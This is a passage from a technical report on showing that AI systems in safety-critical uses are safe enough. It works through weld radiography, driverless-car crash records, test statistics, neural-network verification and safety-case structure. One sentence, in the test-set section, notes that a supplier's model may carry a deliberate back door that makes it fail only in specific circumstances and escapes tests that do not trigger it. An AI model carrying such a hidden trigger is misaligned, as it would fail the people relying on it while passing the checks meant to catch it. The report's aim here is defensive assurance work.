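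Over-reliance is the best-documented problem. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

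| Experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the review, these figures may not apply to a real product in ordinary use, since the researchers simulated the AI. Its suggestions were also wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. But a more accurate AI could make the problem worse by leading people to trust it more.

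The effect could be serious for welds. If people re-read every film the AI had cleared and spotted 80% of the defects it missed, only 0.4 per 1,000 would remain. If knowing that the AI had cleared a film made them spot only 20%, 1.6 per 1,000 would remain, which is over the limit even though every film was re-read. A simple precaution is to hide the AI's result and mix the cleared films with films it flagged.

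Asking people to form an opinion first may not be enough. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read medical radiographs before and after getting feedback from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. The students also became 3.4 points less accurate overall on images that showed disease, which is worrying because those images correspond to defective welds. To prevent a radiographer from withdrawing a correct verdict, the dutyholder could hold a weld whenever the radiographer or the AI reports a defect.

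An AI's influence can also last. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about one kind of sample. People who received this advice misclassified 32% to 35% of those samples, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. In a later phase, people who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24%, compared with 15% for those who had received a warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. Warnings therefore seem worthwhile, though they did not remove the effect.

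This experiment was short and its task was simple, so it reveals little about whether radiographers would lose their skill over several years. A dutyholder that depends on that skill could have them read some films without the AI every month and record the results. If their detection rate fell below the 80% claimed in the safety case, the dutyholder would have to restore it or withdraw the claim.

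ONR also looks at how human errors combine. If three people each miss one error in 50, together they miss only one in 125,000 if their checks are independent, but the second person may check less carefully because the first has already signed the form. ONR therefore wants dutyholders to analyse this dependence, and suggests that its inspectors look more closely at any claimed error rate below one in 100,000. Using different instruments or giving the steps to different people can reduce the dependence.

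### When the model removes more risk than it adds

Some risk will remain after all these controls. To argue that using the model is still safer than not using it, the dutyholder needs estimates of the risk with the model, the risk today and the risk of any reasonable alternative.

The clearest cases are those where a machine takes over dangerous work. Suppose that workers enter a radioactive cell 50 times a year to inspect equipment and receive 0.2 millisieverts each time, or 10 millisieverts a year in total. A learned robot could do the inspections, but someone has to retrieve it whenever it gets stuck, and receives 1 millisievert each time. If this happens four times a year, the total dose falls by 6 millisieverts. If it happens twelve times, the total dose rises by 2. Adelard makes the same point about recovery in general, and thinks the claim is unlikely to succeed where failure or recovery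 is far more hazardous than the original task.

A comparison of averages can also hide changes in who bears the risk. A robot that spares workers some radiation but occasionally damages a pipe might expose the public to a new hazard. Copies of one model can also fail at the same time. In Adelard's example, replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones makes each crash less serious but brings little benefit if a shared fault affects them all.

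In the weld example, suppose radiographers working alone miss 3 of every 20 defects and an AI working alone misses 2. The AI would be an improvement, but the dutyholder would still exceed the limit of 1 if it relied on the AI alone. It would also have to consider using the AI as a second reader while radiographers continued to read every film. If the radiographers missed 15% of the 2 defects the AI missed, 0.3 per 1,000 would remain.

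Compared with re-reading 10% of the cleared films, people would have to read about 866 more films per 1,000 welds. At £350 each, the extra readings would cost about £303,000 and keep 1.54 more defective welds out of service, which is nearly £200,000 per defective weld. That is about four times the £49,000 that *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* gives as the average cost of a missed crack, so a dutyholder could argue either way about whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. If ultrasound achieved a similar result for less, relying on the AI and a few re-readings would be hard to defend.

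## Testing and analysing the trained model

The case for any of these controls uses figures for the model itself, such as 2 defects missed out of 20. Developers get most of these figures by testing the model on data they kept out of training. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks, so developers may also use simulations, mathematical proofs about the network and attempts to explain its answers.

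### Test sets

Developers often make a test set by splitting one collection of data in two. Adelard points out that this kind of test can show that the model fits the data, but not that it will behave as intended in service. If the radiographer who passed 4 mm pores labelled the whole collection, both parts contain the same mistake, and the model scores well by repeating it.

A random split can also put near-copies of the training films into the test. Suppose inspectors take three overlapping films of every weld, and developers shuffle the films and set aside a fifth of them for testing. About 96% of the test films will then show a weld that also appears in the training films, and the model may do well only because it was trained on the same welds. Splitting the collection by weld prevents this. Keeping all the films from one workshop for the test is stricter, because it measures how well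 the model works with unfamiliar equipment.

Independence is harder to show when developers start from another company's trained model, which Adelard says is the case in most commercial projects. The supplier may not disclose its training data, which may include any public images used in the test. Unpublished films from the dutyholder's own plant avoid this problem. The supplier's model may also contain a back door, accidental or deliberate, that makes it fail only in specific circumstances. A test would miss the back door unless one of the films triggered it.

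The test should also cover the operating conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have 75 combinations of daylight, rain and fog, and adding their bands for snow, speed and headlight brightness raises the total to 1,350, which is probably too many to test. Twenty-five well-chosen combinations are enough if testers only require every pair of bands, such as heavy rain and high speed, to occur together at least once. These may miss a dangerous set of three, such as thick fog, twilight and high speed, so testers should add any that the hazard analysis identified.

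Testers then need to report the results for each situation separately. The table shows an illustrative test of the weld AI on 200 defects.

| Defect | Number in test | Found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pores | 120 | 116 | 97% |
| Gaps in line with the X-ray beam | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| Gaps at an angle to the beam | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The overall figure meets a 90% target, but the AI misses most of the angled gaps. Testers should choose how to group the films before they see the results. Otherwise they could hide a weakness by merging two groups, or find one that isn't real by dividing the films until some small group does badly by chance.

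A test also becomes less trustworthy each time developers use it to make a choice. Suppose they train 20 versions of the weld AI, each of which would find 90% of defects in the long run, and test them all on the same 200 defects. If the versions' errors were independent, the best would score about 94% by luck alone. In practice, the versions would share many errors and the effect would be smaller, but the reported score would still be too high. Developers should therefore compare versions on a separate validation set, while someone else keeps the test set and uses it once. If the chosen model fails and the developers retrain it to correct the failures, they need new test films.

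*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar precaution in a software competition, where entrants had to choose their programs' settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

### A test without sound welds

The nuclear weld project, in ONR's account, has no images of sound welds in its training or test sets. The false alarm rate is

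false alarms on sound welds ÷ sound welds tested,

and with no sound welds in the test, both numbers are zero. A program that reported a defect on every film would find all the defects and easily pass the project's 90% target. A model that wrongly flags 2% of sound welds could get the same score as one that wrongly flags 30%. In the weld example, with 980 sound welds per 1,000, the difference would be between about 20 false alarms and 294.

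Films of defective welds also show some sound metal around the defect. If the model locates each defect, testers could count the defects it reports in the sound metal. This is weaker evidence than testing on ordinary films, because films chosen for their defects may not include all the dust, scratches and harmless marks that ordinary films have.

The lack of sound welds also makes the detection rate less reliable. If developers later raise the decision threshold to limit false alarms, the model will miss more defects than it did in the first test. They should measure both error rates with the same model version and threshold.

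### Simulation

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to test in the real world, such as a child running in front of a car at night. A simulator can produce thousands of them, but engineers have to check that its results match reality.

The usual way to check a simulator is to run the same test in simulation and in the real world. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, describes how Daza and colleagues did this for CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran the same planning and control software in CARLA and on a real road, then compared steering angle, distance from the intended path, sideways acceleration and other signals. They measured the match with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two signals rise and fall in exact proportion, and the maximum cross-correlation, which compares the signals after shifting one in time to get the best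 match.

Both measures can make a poor simulator look good. If the simulated car always strayed half as far from its path as the real one, the Pearson correlation would still be 1. If the simulated brakes acted half a second too early, shifting the signal would hide the error, even though a real car at 50 km/h would travel another 7 metres in that time. Engineers also need to compare the size and timing of the signals, and decide how large a difference would change the test's conclusion.

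For a model that reads images, developers should also compare its answers on simulated and real images. Suppose they make 40 welds with known cracks, X-ray them and simulate the same cracks. If the model finds 36 in the simulated X-rays but only 30 in the real ones, the simulator makes cracks too easy to see, and a 90% detection rate in simulation corresponds to about 75% in reality.

Physical test rigs need a similar check. Another project in ONR's account uses AI to judge how runny radioactive sludge is from video of falling drops. The developers will probably train it on a rig that drops materials with known properties, so they will have the right answer for every drop. They will still have to show that real sludge behaves the same way.

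When a simulator's results match those of physical tests, the match supports claims only about similar conditions. For example, a simulator that matches a real car on dry roads is weak evidence about wet ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared. The survey adds that such comparisons do not establish that a car's perception is robust.

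An unvalidated simulator can still help developers find faults. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simple and detailed simulators to search for scenarios in which automated driving software fails. The simple simulators' results may be unreliable, so the researchers repeated every failure found there in a detailed simulator. This removes false failures, but it would miss any run in which a simple simulator wrongly showed the car stopping in time. Missing such runs matters less to a developer looking for faults than to a dutyholder who wants to count successful runs as evidence of safety.

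Simulated results can also be implausible. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refined the limits within which a self-parking car is safe, using a decision tree to derive rules from simulation runs. One rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, but another, for otherwise similar conditions, allows speeds above about 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy. These rules contradict each other, and a car is unlikely to become safe again by going faster. Engineers should check for such problems before anyone uses the rules in a safety case.

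### Proofs about neural networks

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a range. The most common statement is robustness, which means that small changes to an image do not change the answer. For a film x of a defective weld, the formula is

D(x′) > C(x′) for every film x′ in which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and D and C are the model's scores for "defective" and "cleared".

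A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, which is a film within these limits that scores at least as high for "cleared" as for "defective". The solver first tries likely films. If none of them is a counterexample, it calculates upper and lower bounds for the numbers in the network, layer by layer, to prove that no counterexample exists.

For example, a solver might have to prove that the output of a small network never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons that calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them together. Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, which proves only that the output cannot exceed 2. The solver therefore splits the input range at zero. If x is 0 or more, the second neuron gives 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron gives 0 and the output is again at most 1, so the claim is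 true. If the claim were that the output never exceeds 0.8, x = 1 would be a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the network.

Each such neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Better solvers calculate tighter bounds, which avoids most of the splits.

The best-known early results are for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system whose large lookup table researchers had compressed into 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, one of which is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report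 that three solvers each settled all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The table gives results for the winning solver, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice for ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction stays in range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
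| VGG-16, classifies photographs | 138 million | Same answer after changes to one, several or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same answer for five sizes of pixel change | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. The solver proved every claim about a network with 138 million parameters but left many unsettled for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers use more complicated arithmetic, and the designers of the transformer set had also removed the images for which claims were easy to prove. The traffic sign networks show that a high test score does not imply robustness, since two of the three classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The leading solvers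 used the same general approach in 2025, when eight teams took part.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. One network trained this way classified 84% of the test photographs correctly in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The solver proved that 66% would still be classified correctly if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network classified only 57% correctly, and the solver could prove 35%. A network this inaccurate would be no use for reading welds.

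### What a robustness proof leaves out

A robustness proof shows that small changes to a picture will not change a network's output, but it does not show that a car will recognise a pedestrian. No formula defines what a pedestrian looks like, so the proof has to start from a picture that a person has already labelled, and it covers only pictures almost identical to that one. For example, a proof might allow each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If the image shifts by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a dark coat against a pale wall might change from 40 to 200, so the proof no longer applies. Even a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every picture is perfectly robust, because its output never changes.

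For welds, a robustness proof can even reveal a danger. Suppose a solver proves that the AI would still clear a film of a sound weld if any of its pixels darkened by up to 8 levels. A faint crack in that weld might darken the film by only 5 levels, in which case the solver has also proved that the AI would miss it.

Solvers can handle more realistic changes, but so far only over very small ranges. One set of problems in the 2026 competition is about whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 claims, for movements as small as 0.01 mm in either direction. At that scale, covering one metre of movement in a single scene would take 50,000 proofs.

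Another approach adds a second network that generates pictures from a few meaningful numbers. In one example, it generates a picture of the road with a car at a given distance, and the solver checks whether the first network estimates that distance correctly. The claim is then about distance instead of pixels. The best solvers proved 8 of 21 such claims and refuted 12. The proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can produce, and a real road may look different.

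Proofs are most useful for networks with few inputs, such as controllers, because engineers can often write the hazard itself as a formula. The competition included 12 problems about control systems with two to six measured quantities. The claim in each was that, for every state within fixed bounds, the system meets its safety limits and stays in its safe region once there. Solvers proved the claim for six problems and refuted it for the other six. The formula includes a model of how the system moves, so engineers also have to check that model against the real equipment.

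Solvers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded wrong or unsupported answers from 8 of the 13 programs, including 1 from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. ACT, another program, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer claims, 77 more than any other. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Many solvers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed software rounds its numbers.

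A proof is harder to check than a counterexample. A dutyholder can use a second solver, or test the first on networks with known counterexamples, as the competition does. The organisers eventually want solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. This would be particularly helpful for solvers like Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Vibecheck came second with no recorded wrong answers, but few people would want to base a safety case on unchecked code written by an AI.

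### Explanations and confidence scores

A neural network's weights do not show people why it gave an answer, so developers can add an explanation, such as a heat map meant to highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The explanation is faithful if those parts did influence it. Testers can check this by covering the highlighted area and, separately, another area of the same size. If both have the same effect on the score, the map is not informative. Testers can also replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot show what the model learned.

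A heat map can give an assessor an idea to test. If it highlights the marker that one workshop puts on its films, the assessor could remove the marker from 200 films and count how many of the model's answers change. That count is good evidence even if the map is unreliable. Heat maps are less helpful for missed defects, because there is nothing to highlight when the model has not responded to a crack.

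Adelard lists what explainability means in nuclear operations as a topic for future research, so dutyholders have no settled standard for judging explanations. It also calls for research into ways to help operators detect AI errors "beyond explainability", which suggests it doesn't expect explanations to be enough.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, if the model gives each film in a group a 90% chance of showing a sound weld, about 90% of them should show one. Testers can check this by grouping films with similar scores. Models either learn these scores in the same way as their other outputs or derive them from their answers to similar inputs. Adelard doubts that either kind of score is calibrated and advises against relying on them in operation. ONR is more favourable and says that showing levels of uncertainty supports trust. That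 is only desirable if the scores are accurate, because a high score on a wrong answer could make people trust the AI too much.

Even a calibrated score may not help find the errors. In the weld example, the AI clears 962 welds, of which 960 are sound. If it gave each a 99.8% chance of being sound, its scores would be calibrated, but they would not show which two were defective.

Calibration also depends on the mix of films. If half the welds had defects, the same AI would clear about 50 defective welds for every 490 sound ones. Only 91% of the cleared welds would then be sound, but the scores would still be 99.8%.

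## How much testing or operating experience is enough

The lower the failure rate a dutyholder claims, the more tests it needs to support the claim. The nuclear weld project has to show, at 95% confidence, that its AI finds at least 90% of actionable defects, and testing it on a few dozen defects can be enough. A company may need to drive its driverless cars hundreds of millions of miles to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do.

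### Tests without a failure

Suppose a model misses a fraction p of defects. It finds any one defect with probability 1 − p, and n defects in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers need a run so long that a model with an unacceptable p would complete it no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For the weld target, p is 0.1 and the formula gives 28.4, so the AI passes if it finds 29 defects out of 29. To allow one miss, testers add the probability of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side. They then need 46 defects, or 61 if they allow two misses.

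They have to choose one of these plans before they start. Suppose they test 29 defects, extend the test to 46 if the AI misses any, and extend it again to 61 if the AI still has not passed. An AI that finds exactly 90% of defects would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

Good models can also easily fail the shortest test. An AI that finds 98% of defects has only a 56% chance of finding 29 out of 29, but an 88% chance of passing the longer test, which allows up to two misses in 61. A developer who trusts the model should therefore prefer the longer test.

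| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For small probabilities, the number of tests needed is about 3 ÷ p. The last row is the best figure that ONR thinks current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system. For the temperature trip, 30,000 tests are practical, since they take three weeks if each simulated demand takes a minute. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to about 47,000. The same claim for the weld AI would require 30,000 defective welds, and at 20 defects per 1,000 welds, the welders would have to make 1.5 million welds to produce them.

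### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if the tests are independent, they follow the same distribution as cases in use, and the system does not change. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must judge every result correctly. Learned behaviour makes all these conditions harder to meet.

Similar images are not independent tests. Suppose testers use 30 films, three overlapping ones for each of ten defective welds. If the AI always gives the same answer for all three films of a weld, the test contains only ten independent cases, and an AI that finds only 90% of defects would pass by finding all ten 35% of the time.

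For a representative sample, testers need to know how often each kind of case occurs in service and then select cases at random in those proportions. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that simply using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Herd and colleagues consider a single failure probability rarely adequate for learned components, because their performance depends so much on the situation. Their method estimates a separate probability for each situation and combines them:

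overall failure probability = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation).

If the mix of situations changes, engineers can update the first factor and keep the second. The method also measures the uncertainty about each situation. With n observations of success or failure, the remaining uncertainty is 2 ÷ (n + 2), which is 20% after 8 observations and 1% after 198. But the method needs more data. To show a 90% detection rate separately for three types of defect in four thickness bands, testers would need at least 348 defects instead of 29.

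A dutyholder can collect realistic cases by running a model in "shadow mode", where it processes real inputs but nobody acts on its answers. The weld AI could read every film for a year while radiographers made all the decisions. The films would have the same mix of cases as normal operation, but the dutyholder would still have to check a sample of the radiographers' verdicts by another method.

The requirement that the system stay unchanged is awkward because developers usually have to test a retrained model from the beginning. That could mean collecting another 29 defects for the weld AI, or driving millions of miles again for a car.

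### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this approach for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers failure rates such as one per billion hours, roughly what regulators require for catastrophic failures of airliners. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. Even one billion hours is about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running continuously.

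They also showed why redundant software doesn't solve the problem. If two programs each failed independently once in 30,000 hours, they would fail together about once in a billion hours. But to confirm that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the pair as a single system.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record says about the future. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

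∫ e^(−2λt) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = (1/2t) ÷ (1/t) = 1/2,

with both integrals taken from zero to infinity. A perfect record of ten years therefore gives only an even chance of ten more. Littlewood and Strigini looked at other kinds of evidence, such as a good development process and experience with similar products, and doubted that these could close so large a gap.

Airliners do achieve such rates, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators certify them mainly by examining the design, with testing as support. They think learned components cannot currently be understood well enough for this approach. The limits matter a great deal for cars but little for the weld AI, which only has to find nine defects in ten.

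### The record of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to cars. The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Many readers took the calculation as proof that companies could not demonstrate safety by driving.

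Waymo, which Alphabet owns, has now almost driven that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. This doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because their figure assumes no deaths. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Such statistics normally count every crash that involves the vehicle, whoever caused it. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

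The distance needed depends just as much on the human crash rate used as the baseline. The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. In their data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. On this baseline, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough, or 286 million with two. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study period, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says it still has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

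Injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is stronger. The last row of the table uses Waymo's own figures, which imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. The interval in that row is calculated from those two numbers and treats the human rate as exact.

| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with local human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
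|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes that people would report to police | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with non-fatal injuries | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These differences are too large to be luck, but the comparisons are not perfectly fair. Driverless companies had to report almost any contact, whereas people fail to report about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 22%, including the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the comparison. These judgments are subjective, although doubtful cases were counted against the cars. 31 of the 64 cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average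 includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can have a lower crash rate than that average and still drive worse than a careful person.

Crash rates remain uncertain for types of crash with few cases. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate came from three crashes and its uncertainty interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures show 9 injury crashes with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, so the earlier, higher rate was probably due to chance.

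The age of Waymo's cars explains very little of the difference between their injury claims and those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general, and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety features.

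According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate how often their cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash instead of crash rates, so it can include every company that reports crashes. Such a comparison might show that rear-end collisions make up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but not whether the fleet has more of them per mile than human drivers do.

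### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers who have examined a system's design know more about the system than they could learn from its test record alone. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them combine that knowledge with the test record. Assessors state how confident they are, before testing, that the system contains no relevant fault, and then make the least favourable assumption about any fault it might contain.

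Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the trip's program has no fault that could stop it from working, and the program then handles 1,000 simulated demands without failing. If there is a fault after all, and it causes a failure with probability q on each demand, the probability that the program fails on the next demand is

0.1 × q × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰].

The numerator is the probability that the fault exists, stays hidden for 1,000 demands and then causes a failure. The denominator is the probability of 1,000 successes, whether or not the fault exists.

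| How often the fault would cause a failure | Probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 109,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The tests would almost certainly have exposed a frequent fault, and a very rare one adds little risk. The worst case is close to 1 in 1,000, so the assessors can claim a failure probability of about 1 in 25,000 without knowing q. Without the prior confidence, the same 1,000 tests would rule out only probabilities above about 1 in 330. (The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average and the second an upper limit.)

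The result depends heavily on the 90%, which is a judgement. If the assessors were only 50% confident, they could claim no better than about 1 in 3,600. A dutyholder should therefore expect an assessor to ask where the 90% came from.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this method to justify putting a system into service in stages. They say that, with 95% prior confidence, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. A new aircraft type that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year would then need only 10,000 hours of testing, and the first year's record would support the claim for the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to this approach when the confidence comes only from tests and accumulated experience, and points out that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that early users bear more risk, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable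 from the start.

The method is less useful for learned components than for the conventional parts around them, such as a monitor or a trip. Assessors cannot be 90% confident that the weld AI has no fault, because they already know that it misses defects. They could instead state their confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 20 defects, but they would need a reason for that confidence other than the tests, and reading the model's weights does not provide one.

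### Whether a good record shows understanding

People who favour judging systems by outcomes can argue that the purpose of safety work is to prevent harm. A crash counts whether or not anyone predicted its cause, so the crash record includes hazards that the analysts missed. A well-written safety case can still be wrong, but it is hard to dismiss a record of 3 serious crashes where 58 were expected. Insisting on more evidence can also cause harm by delaying deployment. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

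In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) accept that automated cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough because a net figure can hide an unacceptable pattern. In one of their hypothetical examples, road deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They add that a good average does not excuse negligence in a particular case, just as having saved 1,000 lives elsewhere would not excuse a driver in court for killing someone at a red light.

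Their other objections concern the figures themselves. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a careless choice of baseline can make a large improvement appear where there is none or hide a real one. An added safety feature, such as automatic emergency braking, can also hide the harm done by a poor automated driver, which they call a "risk subsidy". Companies add up miles from many software versions, although the latest version may have driven few of them. And because every car runs the same software, one faulty update or a citywide power cut could cause many crashes at once. The usual confidence intervals don't account for this because they assume that crashes are independent.

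Some of these objections have weakened since the paper appeared. Waymo now adjusts its baseline for the areas where its cars drive, and the insurance study largely resolves the concern about newer vehicles. There is also no sign that Waymo has shifted risk from passengers to people outside the car. It reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and 8 with motorcyclists, compared with 43.

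But the school bus example turned out to be close to a real problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator is investigating whether Waymo fixed a defect that could make its cars pass school buses showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. According to The Machine Record (2026), an online case registry, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The hazard therefore does not appear in the crash statistics, even though a child could step out from in front of the bus at any time.

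The investigation has not concluded, and the timing of the incidents is weaker evidence that the update failed than it seems. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 171 million in all the years before, so more incidents might have occurred even if the update had helped. If the regulator finds the fix inadequate, it will mean that Waymo had an excellent injury record without fully understanding why its cars passed the buses.

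A good record shows a low rate of harm so far, in the conditions the system has met. It can also support a claim of understanding if engineers predicted the results, including which situations would cause trouble. Without such predictions, the record gives little reason to expect the same performance in snow, on freeways or after an update. Waymo bases its claim that its cars are "safe enough" on a safety case that it completes before releasing each version, rather than on its record. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked.

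Nuclear dutyholders have even less reason to rely on outcomes, because the harm they guard against is rare. Suppose a plant inspects 10,000 welds with the AI and a 10% re-reading, and about 18 defective welds enter service, against a limit of 10. If each defective weld has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, the plant has a 40% chance of running for five years without a leak.

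## Building the safety case and looking for its faults

After analysing the hazards, choosing controls and testing the model, a dutyholder still has to explain why the results together show that the system is safe enough. For the weld AI, one report might show that the model found 59 of 61 defects, and another that ultrasound found 15 of 20, but neither figure is the number of defective welds that will enter service. The safety case sets out the reasoning that connects these results, so that an assessor can check each step.

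### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as something that establishes trusted facts. The argument is the rule that connects the two. For example, "the trip program responds within one second" is a claim, and a test log is evidence for it. The argument might be that the testers used the same program and processor as the plant. If the plant's processor is slower, the claim can be false even though the log is accurate.

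Evidence rarely directly supports a claim as broad as "the plant is safe". Engineers therefore break it into smaller and smaller claims until a test, calculation or record can support each one.

Many industries draw the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold the strategies for dividing a goal, and circles hold the evidence, which GSN calls solutions. Rounded boxes give the context in which a goal applies, and ovals give assumptions and justifications. Arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, and a small diamond marks a goal that still needs support.

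A reviewer can spot an unsupported goal in such a diagram more easily than in 300 pages of prose. But the diagram shows only that a test report exists, so the reviewer still has to read the report to find out whether the test was any good.

### AMLAS and SACE

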